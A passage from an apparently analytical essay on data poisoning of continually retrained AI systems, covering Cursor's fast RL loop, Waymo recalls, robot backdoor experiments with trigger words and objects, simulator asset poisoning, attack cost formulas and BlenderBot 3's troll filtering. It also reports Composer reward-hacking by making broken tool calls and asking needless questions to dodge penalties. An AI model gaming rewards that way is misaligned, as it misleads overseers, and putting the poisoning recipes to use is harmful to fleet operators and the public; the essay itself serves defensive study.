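None of these companies describes a commercial fleet that updates a shared policy within hours from the behaviour of strangers, though one may exist, since companies publish little about their training. AgiBot would like to take fast learning out of the laboratory, and presents *SOP* as a replacement for training robots offline and one at a time. On its page about the later system, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AgiBot asks readers to imagine bringing home a single robot that makes tea in the morning and cocktails at night, in a kitchen where the counter is higher than the ones it trained on. The customer would arrange the scene, give the instruction and, unless AgiBot had someone watching,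 probably decide whether the tea was a success.

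## What slower retraining prevents and what it only delays

A customer who rates a robot's tea would influence the robot's training in much the same way as a user who rates a chatbot's answers. The harm from a false rating depends partly on how soon the company trains on it and what the company checks first. Slow retraining makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error, and it gives engineers time to look at the data. But it doesn't remove bad data, and it does little to reveal a fault in vehicles already on the road.

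### Where the delay comes from

The loop delay is the time a company takes to collect data, train on it, test the new version and roll it out. Suppose a hypothetical company collects data for 25 days, trains for two, tests for two and takes one day to roll out. Input from the start of the collection period can affect the deployed system after 30 days, but input that arrives just before the cut-off can affect it after only five. A long collection period therefore gives defenders little time to catch late input, and none if nobody checks the data until the period ends. Time spent on testing is more useful, provided the tests check for the right fault.

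All these steps take about five hours for Cursor's coding assistant, Composer. Jackson and colleagues report that each cycle uses billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions. The cycle can be this short because users usually react within an hour of seeing a suggested edit. In a trial, edits by a model trained this way stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

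Cursor's autocomplete has an even shorter cycle. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, rolling out a version and collecting data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, while most other companies release a new model every few months. Cursor's training method works best on data from the version it is about to change, so the company has both a technical and a commercial reason to hurry.

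### What more cycles are worth to an attacker

Cursor releases "as often as" every five hours, so it can complete at most 144 cycles in 30 days, while a monthly loop completes one. The monthly interval is only an illustration, because Waymo and similar companies don't publish their retraining intervals.

An attacker facing monthly retraining could submit 144 different misleading inputs during the month, and all of them might enter the same training run. Retraining 144 times in that month therefore doesn't give the attacker 144 times as many chances. Spreading the inputs over those cycles gains very little if the attacker can't see their effects.

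More retraining cycles help an attacker who can see what each attempt did and adjust the next one. Suppose a company discards examples that look too strange, and an attacker wants to find the cutoff on a scale from 1 to 100. The attacker can halve the remaining range each time by testing its middle, so seven results are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. That takes 35 hours if the system retrains every five hours and seven months if it retrains monthly.

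Even when a model is retrained often, an attacker has difficulty seeing the effect of their own input, because thousands of other people have changed the same model. Jackson and colleagues found the reward signal so noisy that Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress. A monthly release makes the effect even harder to see because it combines a month of everyone's data, probably along with unrelated engineering changes, so an attacker who notices a difference can't tell which input caused it.

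A long collection period also dilutes a sudden burst of hostile examples. If honest users supply 10,000 examples every five hours and a group adds 1,000 hostile ones in an afternoon, the hostile examples make up 9% of a five-hour batch but only 0.07% of a month's. How much this helps is uncertain, because experiments by Hilel and colleagues suggested that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. A longer period doesn't help against someone who adds hostile examples at a steady rate, because their share stays the same however long the period is.

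*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction, between attackers who can poison only a limited number of training rounds and those who poison a constant fraction for as long as the system runs. It proposes a check between rounds that ensures learning still converges if the poisoned rounds become an ever smaller fraction of the total. In this theory, the check matters more than how often the system retrains, because retraining less often reduces the number of rounds but not the fraction that a persistent attacker poisons.

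A single round of poisoned data may also be enough to corrupt a system. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who can poison the data for just one round and never has access to the trained model. The usual defences, such as removing outliers, assume that only a small part of the data is bad, which may not be true within a single round. The systems in that research keep no old examples, but AgiBot's fleets mix old recordings with new ones, which should reduce the effect of one bad batch.

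### Do users expose the failures?

Cursor's Composer learned two bad habits from its rewards. One was making broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, which Cursor fixed by counting those calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company noticed the problem.

The other habit Composer learned, a subtler one, was to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are often useful, but the reward included no eventual penalty for asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

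Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's examples only partly support this. Both habits developed because a reward based on users' responses did not penalize them. Users supplied the evidence, but Cursor's staff had to be monitoring the right metric to spot the second habit.

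The argument is much weaker against a malicious user, who will reward the behaviour they want rather than complain about it. Cursor would then depend on other users to encounter the behaviour and recognise it as wrong. Anyone can recognise a needless question, but the insecure code that Hilel and colleagues taught their model runs normally, so an honest user might well keep it, and Cursor treats an edit that stays in the code as a success. Monitoring would probably miss it too. A planted flaw that affected one task in 10,000 could change the overall rate of editing by at most 0.01 percentage points.

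The autocomplete model shows where a few hostile users would have the most influence. In Cursor's simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If a fraction p of users accept, the average reward is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.25, so one acceptance cancels out three rejections. A handful of people can't push p above 0.25 for a suggestion that thousands of programmers see. But if a suggestion appears only in code that uses an obscure library, the same handful might make up a quarter of the people who see it. Cursor's real formula is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

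### Bad data can outlast the version it spoiled

If someone marked a failed attempt as a success, the recording could stay in a store of old recordings, like the one Wang and colleagues used, and enter one training run after another. Returning to older weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would undo the recording's effect on the model but leave the recording in the store, and the next version might learn from it again.

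The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps only a rolling window of recent successes, so a bad recording eventually drops out. Its influence might last longer, because the policy it helped shape keeps producing new recordings that also enter the window.

Slow retraining can make the source of a fault harder to find. If Cursor saves all 144 versions from a month of five-hour cycles, an engineer who knows what to test for can find the first bad version in eight tests by halving the range each time. The suspect data is then mostly what Cursor collected in one five-hour cycle. Monthly retraining produces only one version, so the engineer has to search the whole month's data, which is 144 times as much.

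This advantage disappears if the fault builds up so gradually that no version is clearly the first bad one. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists poisoning spread over many learning cycles as a subject for future research, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works or how to detect it. Robots in a fleet may also run different versions at the same time, even when doing the same task, so an engineer would need to know which version each robot was using when it misbehaved.

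### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The loop delay is the time an input takes to corrupt a system. How long the public is then exposed to the fault depends on how quickly the company finds and repairs it, and slower retraining doesn't speed up either step. Tay's failures were public and obvious, so Microsoft withdrew it within a day. A driving fault may be harder to notice because it may appear only in rare situations, sometimes with nobody in the car.

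If the cars drive m miles a day, meet the scene s times per mile, and someone notices a fraction d of the failures, the average wait before anyone notices is:

1 / (m · s · d)

For example, a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day and meets the scene once every five million miles will fail once every ten days. If staff notice one failure in four, the average wait is 40 days. Doubling the fleet halves the wait, but it still takes four failures on average for staff to notice one, because that number depends only on the share of failures they notice.

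One of Waymo's recalls suggests how long such a fault can last. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers software dating back to March 2022. The fault may therefore have been present for four years before this event led to a recall, though Waymo doesn't say when it began. Nothing in the report suggests that bad data caused it.

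### Withdrawing a chatbot and repairing a fleet

Microsoft could switch Tay off without stranding anyone, and OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that fixing a fleet of vehicles can take much longer.

American drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature began causing a problem only after a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus might then register that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

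| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known failure, which Waymo picks up through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
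| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages on all 3,067 vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The report doesn't say whether the new prediction method came from retraining. Although nobody had attacked the system, Waymo took 56 days from the first known failure to get a fix into every car. It spent the first 38 days finding the cause and deciding what to do. Waymo knew of no collisions, but it linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

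Waymo's testing missed the problem. The company also didn't catch it in the weeks between the release and its broad deployment, perhaps because the few cars with the new software met few school buses. The fault came from a new change combined with an old feature. Poisoned data could similarly have no noticeable effect until engineers change another part of the system months later.

Waymo wrote new software instead of returning to the release from before 20 August, and the report doesn't explain why. The older release would have lacked every other improvement made since then, and Waymo would presumably have had to check that it still worked with the current maps. Installing the fix in stages was sensible, since a second mistake would have reached only some of the cars at first, but it left the others driving with a known fault for up to 12 more days.

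The fix may also have been incomplete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to a regulator's email (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused because it believed that its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether those fixes were sufficient, since most of the incidents it was examining had occurred after Waymo finished installing them (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

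A company can contain a fault much faster than it can repair one. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final fix on 6 May. OpenAI's quick change to GPT-4o's system prompt served a similar purpose. But Waymo could restrict its vehicles only because it knew which conditions to avoid. Engineers who hadn't identified the trigger of a poisoned behaviour would not know what to restrict.

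Where governments approve vehicle models under UN rules, makers must follow UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since 22 January 2021. The United States, where Waymo's recalls took place, doesn't use this approval system. The regulation (UN, 2021) requires a maker to have a process for identifying how an updated system interacts with other systems. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in such an interaction. The maker must also record each update's purpose, the functions it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for, and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation.

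The regulation requires that a vehicle be able to return to its previous version, or enter a safe state, after a "failed or interrupted update" sent over the air. It doesn't define a failed update, but the surrounding paragraphs deal with battery power, safe installation and telling the user whether the update succeeded, so "failed" most naturally means that the update didn't install properly. Waymo's August release presumably installed without trouble, and so would a policy that had learned something dangerous. On this reading, the rule doesn't require the maker to be able to roll back either one.

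The records required by the 2021 text of UN R156 would show which vehicles received a bad version, but they needn't show which recordings the maker had trained it on. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that the UN's vehicle forum has since voted to amend the regulation.

### What faster robot learning would take away

Slow retraining is still normal for robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on prepared examples, as the default way to adapt a model to a particular robot. Researchers have good reasons to want faster methods. Wang and colleagues argue that a robot that must wait for offline retraining adapts slowly when conditions change. In the *SOP* experiments, four robots brought their shared policy to an 80% success rate in 72 minutes, while a single robot took 174. Such a fleet could presumably learn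 the wrong behavior about as quickly.

Cursor's loop shows that fast retraining can still include testing before release. But Cursor can test a coding model on many computers at once, whereas a physical robot has to carry out each test in real time. *SOP* reports giving its finished policies 50 attempts at folding a T-shirt, with a limit of 500 seconds each. One robot could need almost seven hours for that, and ten robots working at once could still need about 40 minutes. New weights reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, so a company that wanted to keep that pace would have to test in simulation, test only some versions, or try each new one on a few robots first.

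For now, the operators who watch and correct these robots provide some of the protection of a slow release, because they can notice problems as they happen. The *SOP* researchers want to reduce this work by using learned reward models or automatic success detection. If a company did that and also put the robots in public places, the fleet would have neither human observers nor a slow release to protect it. Unless the company tested each update before release, an attacker's main remaining obstacles would be the effort of staging misleading events and whatever filtering the software applied to them.

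## What it costs to stage false experience in the physical world

Anyone with a traffic cone can stop a driverless car at little expense. Changing what a fleet has learned costs much more, because the company has to keep the recording and the training process has to treat the vehicle's bad behavior in it as good. People who can send files to a robot maker avoid most of that expense because they don't have to stage events in front of its robots.

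### A tweet and a traffic cone

In autumn 2026 a man in Denver trapped dozens of Waymo's cars. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how he pulled his Toyota in front of a car, set out orange cones, and threw eggs. Waymo's cars treat the cones as marking a no-go zone. His equipment was cheap, but he had to appear in person in front of a vehicle with cameras. Witnesses could describe his ponytail and beard, and his car is registered to a company that supplies Lyft drivers, whereas a user who dictated a post to Tay exposed only an account name.

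| | Message to a chatbot | Staged event on a street |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Usually none | Props, a vehicle, perhaps helpers |
| Time | Seconds | Minutes or hours, plus preparation |
| Presence | Anywhere with a connection | At the spot when a vehicle arrives |
| Risk of identification | An account, possibly under a false name | A face and a number plate |
| Repeatability | Exact copies, from many accounts | Light, traffic and camera angle change each time |
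| Control over the record | Every word of the message | Part of what the sensors see |

Being identifiable has so far had few consequences for the man in Denver. Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office declined to press charges because he had done no damage, although it was collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo put its losses at about $2,000. Someone whose staged event caused a crash would presumably face much more serious consequences.

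Repeatability is a bigger obstacle than it sounds, because a learned trigger has to look similar enough each time for the policy to recognise it. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier attacks on a real robot arm, both using a visible object as the trigger. The object made the arm fail in 36% to 76% of trials, depending on the task and the model. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. Their own trigger, a slight change in the arm's starting position, worked in about 90% or more of trials. These tests took place at a workbench, where conditions vary much less than on a street.

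Physical deception can take a lot of preparation. In Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert made Google Maps display a traffic jam by pulling a cart holding 99 phones through the streets. According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he needed more than a year to borrow and rent enough phones for a single day, though someone later managed it with as few as 20. Another Android Authority article reports that the jam disappeared if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed, so data from ordinary traffic would have cancelled it on a busy street. Weckert changed a live map, which is a form of shared memory, but did not retrain anything.

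### What the attacker gets for the trouble

Tay's users saw their result at once and could post a screenshot of it. Weckert also saw his result at once, because the map changed while he walked, and he could put the video on YouTube. The man in Denver stranded a car, and like the others he didn't need the system to learn anything.

Someone who stages a scene to change a fleet's policy would have to wait for the company to retrain, and might never be able to identify the effect. They would have nothing to show an audience on 4chan. This would probably deter most of the people who attacked Tay, since they wanted to be entertained the same day.

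The people still likely to stage false experience in the physical world are those with more patience and a stronger reason, such as a saboteur, a competitor, or a driver who is losing work to the machines. Because the car was linked to Lyft, Tangermann suggests that the man in Denver may have been such a driver, but nobody has established his motive. Even a driver with that grievance gains more from blocking a car today than from slightly altering next month's software.

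A person can also give a fleet misleading experience without meaning to. Residents might repeatedly block driverless cars just to reduce the number on their street. If the fleet then learned from the recordings to hesitate there, the residents would have poisoned its data without any extra effort. A company that considers only deliberate attackers will underestimate how much staged experience it receives.

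### The price of one retained example

Let C be the cost of staging one event and m the number of vehicles that record it. The company uploads each recording with probability u, and an uploaded recording survives curation with probability k. On average the event yields m · u · k retained examples, so the cost of each is:

cost per retained example = C / (m · u · k)

Companies don't publish the share of recordings they upload (u) or the share of those that survive curation (k), so all the values here are illustrative. Suppose an event costs $200 to stage, the company uploads 5% of recordings, and half of those survive curation. If one car records the event, each retained example costs $200 / (1 × 0.05 × 0.5), or $8,000. If twenty cars record it, the cost falls to $400. For comparison, if a message to a chatbot takes a cent's worth of someone's time and the company keeps one message in a hundred,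 each retained example costs $1.

In a city with many driverless taxis, one event could realistically produce twenty recordings. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes 23 Waymo cars lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van was apparently parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from going around it. Nothing suggests that anyone staged this.

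But twenty recordings of one scene are not twenty independent examples. They show the same van on the same street in the same light, and most of the cars in such a queue would mainly have recorded the back of another Waymo. A standard statistical formula gives a rough idea of how much the overlap matters:

n_eff = m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n_eff is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the recordings, and ρ is the correlation between recordings, from 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.9, twenty recordings carry about as much information as 1.1 independent examples.

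Similar recordings may also be kept or discarded together. If the company's software decided on each one separately, the chance of keeping at least one of the twenty would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If it treated all twenty alike, it would keep the whole set 2.5% of the time and otherwise keep nothing. An attacker would then have to stage 40 events on average, for $8,000, to get one set of twenty near-copies into the data. That is still $400 per recording, but about $7,200 per independent example, which removes most of the saving.

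Near-copies of a scene are still useful to an attacker, since they strengthen whatever the policy learns about that scene. Someone who wanted cars to misbehave at one junction might not need variety. A simulator like Waymo's could also supply that variety.

Both u and k also depend on what the attacker stages. A strange scene is more likely to be uploaded, but the company's staff or software may then examine it more closely. If the strangeness raised u from 0.05 to 0.5 and lowered k from 0.5 to 0.05, the price would stay the same.

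Even a retained example can be harmless. If a car correctly stops for a cone, training on the recording teaches the fleet nothing false. As with chatbot ratings, the vehicle must also misbehave (probability p), and the scoring system must rate that behaviour as good (probability q). If p is 0.5 and q is 0.02, only one retained example in a hundred reinforces the wrong behaviour, so the cost rises from $400 per retained example to $40,000 per harmful one. An attacker would therefore save far more by fooling the scoring system than by finding cheaper cones.

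### Two or three episodes can be enough

The total cost depends on how many bad examples it takes to change a policy. Recent experiments suggest that very few can be enough, at least for small datasets.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained smolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to make a robot arm pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They used 320 genuine 15-second recordings of the task, then trained other versions with one or three poisoned recordings added. To make a poisoned recording, they copied a genuine one, froze the picture on its first frame, put an invented trigger word in front of the instruction, and replaced every movement with a single fixed position of the joints.

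With three poisoned episodes, the robot failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word, locking into the fixed position instead of reaching for the brick. With one poisoned episode, it still moved roughly as it should but succeeded only 6.7% of the time. When the word was absent, all the versions succeeded about half the time, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

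The odd word also lowered the success rate of the model trained without poisoned data, to 27.8%. The poisoning therefore accounts for the fall from 27.8% to zero, not the whole difference between 50% and zero.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried the harder task of making a robot do something other than what it was instructed to do. Their trigger was a blue cup on the table. For each of four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, they trained on 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, in which the robot put the cup on a plate instead. When the cup was present, the robot put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, it completed the instructed task in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a model trained without poisoned data.

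These attackers also controlled the training procedure. They used the model itself to adjust the cup's appearance, and trained the honest and poisoned demonstrations through separate sets of added weights so that the honest ones wouldn't mask the effect of the poisoned ones. In simulations with 1% of the data poisoned, models trained this way completed the attackers' task 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the better of two earlier methods, which mixed all the demonstrations together in ordinary training.

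But the earlier methods made the robot fail its instructed task in about four out of five trials. Someone who only wants to disrupt a robot may therefore need much less control over its training than someone who wants to redirect it. Redirection can also persist after further training. In one simulated test of Huang and colleagues' method, 5,000 more training steps on clean data reduced the rate of redirection only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

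Industrial arms are vulnerable too. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) modified five episodes, a tenth of the data, so that an arm would drop a part when a common workshop object was in view. The attack worked in 80 to 100% of trials on two commercial arms, and the arms did their normal work equally well when the object was absent.

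It is unclear whether such small numbers would be enough for a fleet. Bühler and Schutera cite research in which 250 poisoned samples corrupted language models of very different sizes, which suggests that the count matters more than the share. They say it is an open question whether this holds for larger robot datasets. At the illustrative price of $400 each, three retained examples cost $1,200. If an attacker instead needed 1% of a million retained examples, the cost would be $4 million, not counting recordings in which the vehicle behaved correctly.

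### What a passer-by does not control

In all these experiments the attackers supplied complete training episodes, including the robot's movements. A passer-by controls only part of the scene. Someone could put a blue cup on a robot's table, but a robot that had not already learned the wrong response would normally ignore the cup and do its job. The recording would then pair the cup with the correct movement, and training on it would teach the robot to keep ignoring the cup.

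An attacker can sometimes corrupt a policy without staging false movements, though. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a policy to drive in a simple racing game by imitating recorded driving. They added a small red patch to 5% of the pictures in which the driver was accelerating (2.3% of the dataset) and left every action unchanged. When they later showed the policy the patch, it accelerated about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Its normal score barely changed, from 841 to 839.

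This experiment is the closest to what a person on a pavement might do, since that person can add an object to a scene without touching the controls. But Kalra and colleagues edited the dataset after it was recorded, so they knew which pictures showed acceleration and could put the patch in the same corner every time. A passer-by would have to predict when cars were about to accelerate, and the object would appear at a different place and size in each picture. If the required share stayed at 2.3%, the passer-by would also have to do this for a substantial part of the fleet's training data.

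Researchers who design these attacks generally assume the attacker has better access than a passer-by. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician, and point out that robots often work in closed sites where even placing a visible trigger would need help from authorised staff. In *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write that attacks with physical triggers assume access that is "often unrealistic in practice".

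Outsiders and staff differ widely in how much of a training record they can control. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Who | What they control | What they usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Part of the scene | The instruction, the movement and the success label |
| Customer | The instruction, much of the scene at home, perhaps a rating | The movement, unless they can take over the controls |
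| Operator | Movements during a takeover, resets and often success labels | Which records the company keeps |
| Contributor to an open dataset | The pictures, instruction and movements in a whole episode | Whether anyone trains on it |

A passer-by can make a robot fail, but interruptions alone may have little effect on a large fleet. During the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one of the robots developed a local fault every 22 minutes on average, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time. A customer has more influence, especially one who owns the car and can take the wheel, because the company might treat the takeover as an example of correct driving.

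Operators can supply both the wrong movement and the label that approves it, but they are employees or contractors, so the company knows who they are and can check their work. An outside supplier of operator recordings may be harder to supervise. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a supplier that alters only the video in its recordings. The recordings still look safe and would train a good policy if the customer used them directly. They cause harm if the customer feeds them to a world model that generates synthetic robot experience for further training. The supplier would need detailed access to the customer's world model, which is a demanding assumption.

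Contributors to open datasets have the most control because they don't have to stage anything in the physical world. Bühler and Schutera's poisoned episodes were edited copies that no robot ever performed. A collection that hobbyists and laboratories had assembled on LeRobot, an open robotics platform, held about 22,900 episodes when the researchers looked at it. Matching the 1% share in their experiment would take roughly 230 edited episodes, which someone could make from existing recordings without owning a robot.

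Contributors can corrupt a robot's training without supplying any episodes. Many developers train robots in simulators, using 3D models of objects downloaded from public libraries. Each object has a visible shape and a simpler hidden one, which the simulator uses to calculate contact. Xu and colleagues altered only the hidden shape. Policies trained on the altered objects picked them up in 89% of simulated attempts on average, so the policies appeared ready for use. On a real arm, the alteration cut the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points across three objects.

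Any registered user can upload to such a library. In one that Xu and colleagues examined, outside accounts had contributed 2,268 of the 3,358 models, and users had downloaded those more than 4.29 million times. Many downloads never lead to a trained robot, but a contributor working from home with an ordinary account can reach thousands of developers with one upload. The cost of physical staging doesn't protect a company that trains on such material, so its position is closer to that of a chatbot company that trains on text from strangers.

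### The nearest thing to a real case

None of these papers or news reports describes anyone changing a deployed fleet's policy by staging events. The man in Denver stopped cars, but nobody has reported any effect on Waymo's training. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a company might mistake such a change for an ordinary software fault, and would have little reason to publish the real cause if it found it.

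The closest documented example is benign. Chuck Cook, a Tesla owner in Jacksonville, Florida, repeatedly filmed his car attempting a difficult left turn across several lanes of fast traffic. Torque News' *Elon Musk Praises Tesla's AI Team* quotes Tesla's July 2022 release notes, which list an improvement for "Chuck Cook style" left turns. The following month, Teslarati (2022) reported that a new version of the driving software handled the turn much better and that Elon Musk had thanked Cook for providing a tough case.

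One customer, Chuck Cook, had thus influenced software that Tesla was preparing to send to all its testers. He openly exposed a real weakness, so this was not poisoning. Tesla probably did not rely only on his recordings. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla tests FSD V12 on Chuck Cook’s unprotected left turn* describes Cook spotting a Tesla test car on the loop where he usually drove, and reports that the company's engineers had been working on the turn for more than a year. Cook's videos may have mattered mainly because they persuaded Tesla to collect its own data there.

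Tesla's treatment of Cook may not have been unusual. Electrek (2024) relays a Business Insider report, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, that Tesla gave special attention to data from Musk's own cars and "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers. For such a customer, u and k could both be close to 1, so the illustrative $200 event would produce a retained example for about $200 with only one car. But an attacker would find this hard to exploit, because engineers who examine a driver's clips that closely are also more likely to notice staging.

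## How well filtering and curation separate good contributors from bad

Tesla's engineers could study Chuck Cook's clips closely because he was a single well-known driver. A company with many thousands of contributors needs software or hired reviewers to decide whose data to trust. The best-documented attempt to do this with the public is Meta's work on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that improved by learning from a crowd that included many hostile users. Paid reviewers seem to have helped more than troll-detection software. A fleet operator can also hire reviewers, but most troll filters depend on knowing who was responsible for each contribution, and the operator often won't know that about an odd recording.

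### The people who talked to BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay as a warning about adversarial users. They planned to retrain the model in large batches and never update it as conversations came in. Like Tay, BlenderBot 3 had filters from the start. A classifier and a keyword list checked each user's message and each reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and pick a reason for a thumbs-down, such as "off topic" or "rude".

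Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. About 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cutoff they call "relatively arbitrary". Two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length, which was 23 messages.

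The share of hostile users also depended on publicity. A small advertised trial before the launch had attracted much less hostility. After the launch and the press coverage, many users wanted to argue about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A filter tuned during a quiet period may therefore receive input from a very different mix of users after a news story.

Meta paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, with three people voting on each. They rated 75% of users' messages as good in ordinary conversations but only 45% in adversarial ones. The bot did better in both, at 85% and 77%, so imitating users was likely to make it worse. The researchers confirmed this on a small version of the model. When they trained it to copy what people had typed, which is roughly how Tay learned according to the popular story, the share of good replies fell from 83.3% to 79.0%,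 as judged by an automatic scoring model.

Hostile users' ratings were more reliable than their messages. In adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those they hadn't rated. The gap was somewhat larger in ordinary conversations, at 92% and 85%. Someone who enjoys provoking a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly, so a company that ignores all rude users will lose some useful ratings.

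The crowdworkers often disagreed with well-meaning users' ratings. Even in ordinary conversations, they saw nothing wrong with 44% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate.

### What Meta trained on

Users had rated fewer than 5% of the bot's replies. To label the rest, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a person would call a reply good or bad. They compared several sources of ratings for training it.

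| Ratings used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 from users | 80.7% |
| The same ratings, without those from suspect users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 from crowdworkers | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' ratings plus the filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Meta treated users as suspect if too many of their ratings disagreed with the predictions of a model trained on other data. Removing these users raised the test score by 1.3 percentage points, while replacing users' ratings with a quarter as many from crowdworkers raised it by 8.1. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because the test measured agreement with other crowdworkers, but the gap is large. Once Meta had the crowdworkers' ratings, adding the filtered users' ratings raised the score by only 0.4 points.

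Meta also trained the final reward model on public examples of safe and unsafe text. It used this model to label the bot's past replies, then trained the chat model to imitate the good ones. For the bad ones it used a method called Cringe loss, which pairs each word of a reply with another word the chat model had rated as likely at that point, and trains the model to prefer the alternative. For the full-sized model, the researchers discarded replies labelled good if they came from conversations with users who had produced unsafe messages. They repeated the process for three rounds, and from the second round accepted a label only if the reward model's confidence was above 80%.

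Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the replies from the resulting model, BlenderBot 3x, as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In live use, people liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. However, the researchers measured the 94.4% on 213 conversations they had selected as safe, so it is weak evidence of how well the model coped with trolls.

They tested that separately on the small version. In the most hostile conversations, the original model gave a safe reply 64.2% of the time. After training on the reward model's labels, that share fell to 59.8%, even though the model's replies had improved in general. The researchers suggest that the reward model weighed many qualities besides safety and that some approved replies were unsafe. They then wrote new training examples in which the bot declined to discuss a sensitive subject, and others showing harmless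 conversations in which declining would be wrong. These raised the safe share to 99.6%. Selecting the best of what a system has already done can't teach it a response it has rarely given, which is presumably one reason Waymo generates better alternatives to the poor driving in its logs.

### Judging an example by its author

Meta's method for spotting suspect users came from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), in which Ju, Xu and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix. Simulated users submit short texts labelled safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Each experiment had 200 texts, about ten per user. Half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the basic version.

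When every user was honest, the trained classifier made errors 4% of the time. With the trolls included, it made errors 31% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then tried to remove the trolls' examples before training. One method gives each example x a trust score:

score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

Here f(x) measures how plausible the label is. A model that has not trained on this example estimates the probability p that the text is unsafe, and f(x) is p if the user labelled it unsafe and 1 − p if the user labelled it safe. g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the relative weights of f and g.

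Suppose two people label the same borderline message as safe, and the model assigns a 0.6 probability that it is unsafe, so f is 0.4 for both. The first person's other labels average 0.9 and the second person's average 0.3. If α is 0.5, the first person's example scores 0.65 and the second's scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the company keeps the first example and discards the second, although the text and label are identical.

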